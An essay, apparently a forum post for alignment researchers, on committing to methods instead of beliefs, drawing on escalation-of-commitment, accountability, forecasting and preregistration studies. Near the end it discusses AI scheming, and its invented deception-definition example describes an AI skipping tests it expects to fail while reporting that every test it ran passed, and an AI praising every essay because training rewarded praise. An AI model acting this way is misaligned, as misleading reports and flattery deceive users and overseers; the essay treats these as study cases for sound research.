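An author who has told readers that an idea is right can stay consistent only by continuing to defend it. If the author had instead promised to run a particular test by March and post the result, whatever it was, they could abandon the idea after a bad result and still keep their promise. Skipping the test would then be more embarrassing than giving up the idea.

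Committing to a method works only if people care as much about following a procedure they promised to use as about standing by a belief they have stated. Most of the relevant experiments come from business research, where people who have put money into a failing project decide whether to put in more. Psychologists call the tendency to keep investing escalation of commitment. It resembles lock-in, though a project that loses money fails more visibly than an argument does.

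### Six ways to cut losses

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways of getting people to stop backing a failing investment. Participants invested in a course of action, heard that it was going badly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. The table follows Pala, Vriens and Vennix's account in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| What the researchers did | Spending after bad news |
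|---|---|
| Asked people to outline the pros and cons of each option before deciding | No clear reduction |
| Asked people to set minimum targets and change policy if they missed them | Fell |
| Reduced people's worries about having to justify themselves | Fell |
| Told people that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No clear reduction |
| Told people that evaluators would judge how they made the decision | Fell |
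| Told people that evaluators would judge how well the first investment turned out | Rose |

Listing pros and cons did not help, which suggests that an "Objections" section may not keep authors honest. The last two rows are the original case for process accountability, which means judging people on how they reached a decision. Someone judged only on how the first investment turns out has a strong reason to try to rescue it, while someone judged on their reasoning can drop the project and still be evaluated well.

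The accountability results may not be real. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They then ran a second experiment with more people and stronger instructions about accountability, and again found none. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists theirs as the only replication attempt on record.

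Even escalation of commitment itself is less well established than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one mixed and one failed replication of Staw's original 1976 experiment, while *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support.

Moser, Wolff and Soucek were more optimistic in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*. They analysed the decisions of 76 students who each mentored an imaginary trainee for up to eight stages, with mostly bad news about him. At each stage, a student could read some messages about the trainee and then keep, dismiss or transfer him. One group read that a committee had picked the trainee, and a second group read that they had picked him themselves. A third group also read that they had picked him, but expected to explain the quality of their decisions to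 a panel of experts.

Students who had picked Mayer and expected no panel kept him longest, but there is little evidence that expecting a panel made students drop him sooner. One analysis assumed that the students who had picked him and expected a panel would fall between the other two groups, so its result came mostly from the difference between those two. Another analysis combined the students expecting a panel with those who had not picked him.

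The panel had a clearer effect on what students read. Among those who had picked Mayer, facing a panel cut the odds of favouring good news over an even selection to about a quarter. But this benefit came mainly in the early stages, and students in general favoured good news more often in later ones. Moser and his colleagues point out that gathering information takes time, and that people keep confirming their original choice as they do it, so they have more to justify. An author who promises to weigh every objection fairly might do so for the second post in a series but be much less fair by the seventh.

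### Who should write the stopping rule?

A stopping rule states in advance what result will end a project. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five ways of discouraging senior executives from persisting with a failing new product. The most effective were giving the executives a rule fixed in advance and bringing in someone new to make the decision. Rules that the executives wrote for themselves at the launch had little effect. Better information also had little effect because, as Pala and colleagues explain, managers distorted it to justify carrying on.

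This is hard to reconcile with Simonson and Staw's finding that people who set their own minimum targets spent less. Perhaps the executives set themselves easier targets, or were better at explaining why a missed target didn't count. An author can't know which study is the better guide, but can prepare for the worse case with little effort by asking a critic to write the stopping rule. A colleague who had no part in the posts could also judge whether the idea has met it.

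The wording of the rule matters too. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) had people make if-then plans either to act when a strategy failed or to reflect on how things were going. Both plans made people more likely to give up if their experience before the failure had been bad. If it had been good, only the people who had planned to act still gave up at a high rate.

A researcher writing a popular series is in that second position when readers praise the first three posts and then someone raises a serious objection to the fourth. "If someone breaks case 3, I'll reconsider" commits the researcher only to reflection, whereas "If someone breaks case 3, I'll add a note to the top of post 2 withdrawing the claim" commits them to an action that readers can check.

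Pala and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students could invest up to €1 million in a supermarket's new strategy. They invested about €759,000 on average, then learned that the strategy was doing badly. Students who got no help invested another €624,000. Those who received a list of factors for the company to monitor invested €489,000, and those who received a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the diagram clearly reduced further investment compared with no help, and the difference between the diagram and the list could easily be due to chance. The researchers supplied the factors in both cases, so the students did not have to think of the awkward ones themselves.

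### Judging forecasters on their methods

Dropping a project sooner is an improvement only if the project should have been dropped. A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, measured accuracy directly. For ten months from August 2014, people forecast up to 137 events in world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on their accuracy, their method, or both, weighted equally.

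Half of the method score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing links. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful the written explanations were.

The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75% to the correct answer on a two-option question scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The averaged forecasts of people judged on accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for those judged on method and 0.30 for those judged on both. On two-option questions, those scores are equivalent to always giving the correct answer 63%, 59% and 61%. People who weren't judged scored 0.41, but the organisers had recruited them separately and given them no training, so that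 gap is harder to interpret.

Forecasters judged on their method made worse forecasts than those judged on their results. But political forecasts are settled within months, while a claim about how very advanced AI will behave may have no answer for years. Forecasters judged on method also shared their knowledge more usefully, in explanations that improved other people's accuracy. This matters a lot on a forum, where readers are supposed to learn from each other's reasoning.

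Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between judging people by their outcomes and judging them by their methods. Judging outcomes worked better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and judging methods worked better on simple tasks, by almost a full standard deviation. It isn't clear how the raters would have scored alignment research, which sounds complex, because they gave thinking up ideas for a new product the lowest possible complexity score.

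The results also varied greatly within both groups of tasks. The sample sizes listed in the paper add up to 1,362 instead of the stated 1,080, apparently because the paper mistakenly lists the tournament's figures for one experiment. The safest reading is that process accountability sometimes helps, but nobody can yet say reliably when.

### Fixing the question before the answer

Scientists can commit to a method by preregistering a study. They write down their hypothesis, how much data they will collect, which data they will exclude and how they will analyse the rest. They put this plan in a public registry that records the date before they look at the results. They can still try other analyses, but readers can tell which ones they had planned.

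The date matters because a researcher with enough freedom can find support for almost anything. If 20 independent analyses each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

A registered report also gives researchers the same publication whether they confirm or refute their hypothesis. Reviewers criticise the question and the method while the researchers can still change them, and the journal then promises to publish the paper if the researchers do what they said. Afterwards, reviewers check whether they did.

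In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would explain some of the gap. Of the 71 reports, 41 were replications, and only 39% of those supported the hypothesis. But even among the 30 original studies, only half did. The figure of 96% is also too high to be a fair record of what psychologists find. If every study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 80% would support their hypotheses even if all the hypotheses were true.

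Researchers don't always follow the plans they publish. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered studies from one psychology journal with their plans. Two had no departures. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Many changes of plan are sensible, but readers who aren't told about them will think the researchers did what they had promised, so somebody has to compare the plan with the result. Forum authors can edit their posts, so an author who promises to follow a method should also keep a copy of the plan somewhere they don't control.

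### Predictions about a mouse, and about scheming

Some alignment researchers have recorded predictions without formally preregistering a study. Alex Turner's team did so in 2023 while studying a neural network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top-right corner, so the network might have learned to seek the cheese, the corner, or some mixture of the two. The team hoped to learn how such a network works internally and to test ideas from Turner's shard theory.

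Turner, writing as TurnTrout, explained in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that team members had individually recorded predictions throughout the project to reduce "self-delusion from hindsight bias" and to notice when a result surprised them. Before publishing the results, he invited readers to make predictions too, especially anyone who might later want to say they had known all along.

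Good scores on such predictions would support shard theory only if other theories predicted something different. Suppose shard theory gives a result an 80% probability and a rival theory gives it 75%. If the result occurs, the odds for shard theory over its rival rise by a factor of only 80/75, or about 1.07. If the rival had given it 20%, the odds would rise by a factor of 4. Before recording a prediction, an author should therefore ask someone who rejects the theory to make one too.

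Predictions also don't protect against weak analysis. The team's first report described four features of a maze that seemed to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. In a later analysis, Peli, who worked with Turner, found strong evidence for two and weak evidence for a third. The fourth was a statistical artefact, as the team had suspected. The team might have caught this earlier with an analysis plan written before anyone saw the data.

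Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a different kind of advance statement in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025). An AI system is scheming if it secretly works towards its own aims while pretending to share those of the people in charge. Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts would be scheming. He then considered which observations should change his mind, including how much reasoning such systems do without writing it down. Readers learn more from this than from a confidence label, because they can see how the author's belief should respond to new evidence as well as what he believes now.

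It also limits the author in both directions. Suppose an author starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks a test has a 20% chance of looking alarming. If an alarming result would raise the estimate to 65%, a reassuring one must lower it to 15%, because 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.25. An author who would become more worried after an alarming result but no less worried after a reassuring one is inconsistent. Readers can notice this before anyone runs the test, when the author has no result to explain away.

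### What if there are no data?

Many alignment posts propose a definition or an argument and involve no data collection. After the Alignment Journal announced its plans in March 2026, a reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental set-up, before the results were known, to reduce publication bias. A founder replied that the editorial board would decide, but personally thought it was probably a low priority given the cost. The founder expected foundational and conceptual work to be less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and said that registering it in advance would be "more like pre-registering numerical math papers". The founder also invited anyone who saw a serious publication bias problem in the alignment literature to say more. The reader accepted the answer for conceptual work.

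The founder was right that a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author predicted it. But researchers doing conceptual work can still choose examples after seeing which ones fit, change the meaning of a term in response to a counterexample, or put off a verdict indefinitely.

An author can give up much of that freedom by setting in advance the question, the cases the idea must handle, the stopping condition and a date for reviewing the idea. ARC did part of this in its contest by publishing the counterexamples that any new proposal had to handle.

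### A commitment for a definition

Suppose an author has a new definition of deception by AI systems and opens the post with this invented note:

> I'm asking whether this definition covers everything we should call deception by an AI system: "A system deceives a user when it says something it represents as false and the user believes it." I've listed three cases, with the answer a good definition should give for each. A colleague who doubts the idea will add two more, and we'll agree on the answers before I apply the definition to them. I'm allowed to repair the definition once. If the repaired version gets any case wrong, or if I want to change an agreed answer, I'll add a note here saying I no longer think it covers deception in general. I'll post the outcome on 1 June 2027, whether or not I've finished.

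If a system skips the tests it expects to fail and then says that every test it ran has passed, it is deceiving the user, but the definition doesn't cover this case because the statement is true. The author uses the one permitted repair to revise the definition: "A system deceives a user when it chooses what to communicate because this will make the user believe something the system represents as false." The last two cases in the table came from the colleague.

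| Case | Agreed answer | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system repeats an error from its training without recognising it | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| A system truthfully says that every test it ran passed, but skipped the ones it expected to fail | Deception | Not deception (wrong) | Deception |
| A system writes a ghost story for a reader who doesn't believe in ghosts | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
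| A system tells a beginner that electrons orbit like planets, because this is easy to follow | Not deception | Deception (wrong) | Not deception |
| A system praises every essay because training rewarded praise, without representing any essay as bad | Deception | Not deception (wrong) | Not deception (wrong) |

The author agreed to the answer before seeing how much trouble it would cause, so they have to post the note, even though they will now be tempted to say that the flattering system isn't deceiving anyone. That may be true, since people could reasonably disagree about the case. The author can still claim that the definition works for systems that represent the truth and hide it. That claim is narrower and probably more useful to a critic.

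Without the colleague's cases, the repaired definition would have passed every test, and the author would have had a public success to defend. The rule could also reject a good definition because of one bad intuition, so an author whose definition fails withdraws the general claim but doesn't abandon the project. A quick take hardly needs this procedure, but an author about to write seven more posts using the definition could easily justify the extra day.

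### Growing attached to the method

Researchers can get attached to methods as well, as some interpretability researchers may have done with sparse autoencoders.

*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes how people can err when conditions keep changing, either by following rules too closely or by straying too far from them. People who expect others to judge their method have a motive to follow it too closely, because they can say they followed best practice. An author could publish a question, five cases and a review date for every post without ever asking whether the definitions help anyone build a safer system.

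People can also learn to satisfy a measure of good method without thinking any better. Among earlier forecasters, who weren't rewarded for citing links, doing so correlated with accuracy. But once links count towards a score, anyone can add more just to raise it. The tournament's organisers told forecasters roughly how the score worked but not exactly which habits it included, whereas an author who writes their own test knows exactly what will pass.

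Attachment to a method does less damage if the method can give an unwelcome answer. Someone who only collects examples that support an idea has also committed to a method, but it will never give them a reason to drop the idea. The definition, by contrast, could have failed on any of the five cases, and it failed on one.

The promise should also have an end. An author can commit to a method for one question until the review date, and say in advance what would show the method was wrong. If critics agreed with all five answers about deception but still had no use for the definition, that would be a bad sign. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help then, and the author would need to ask those critics what they had wanted a definition for.
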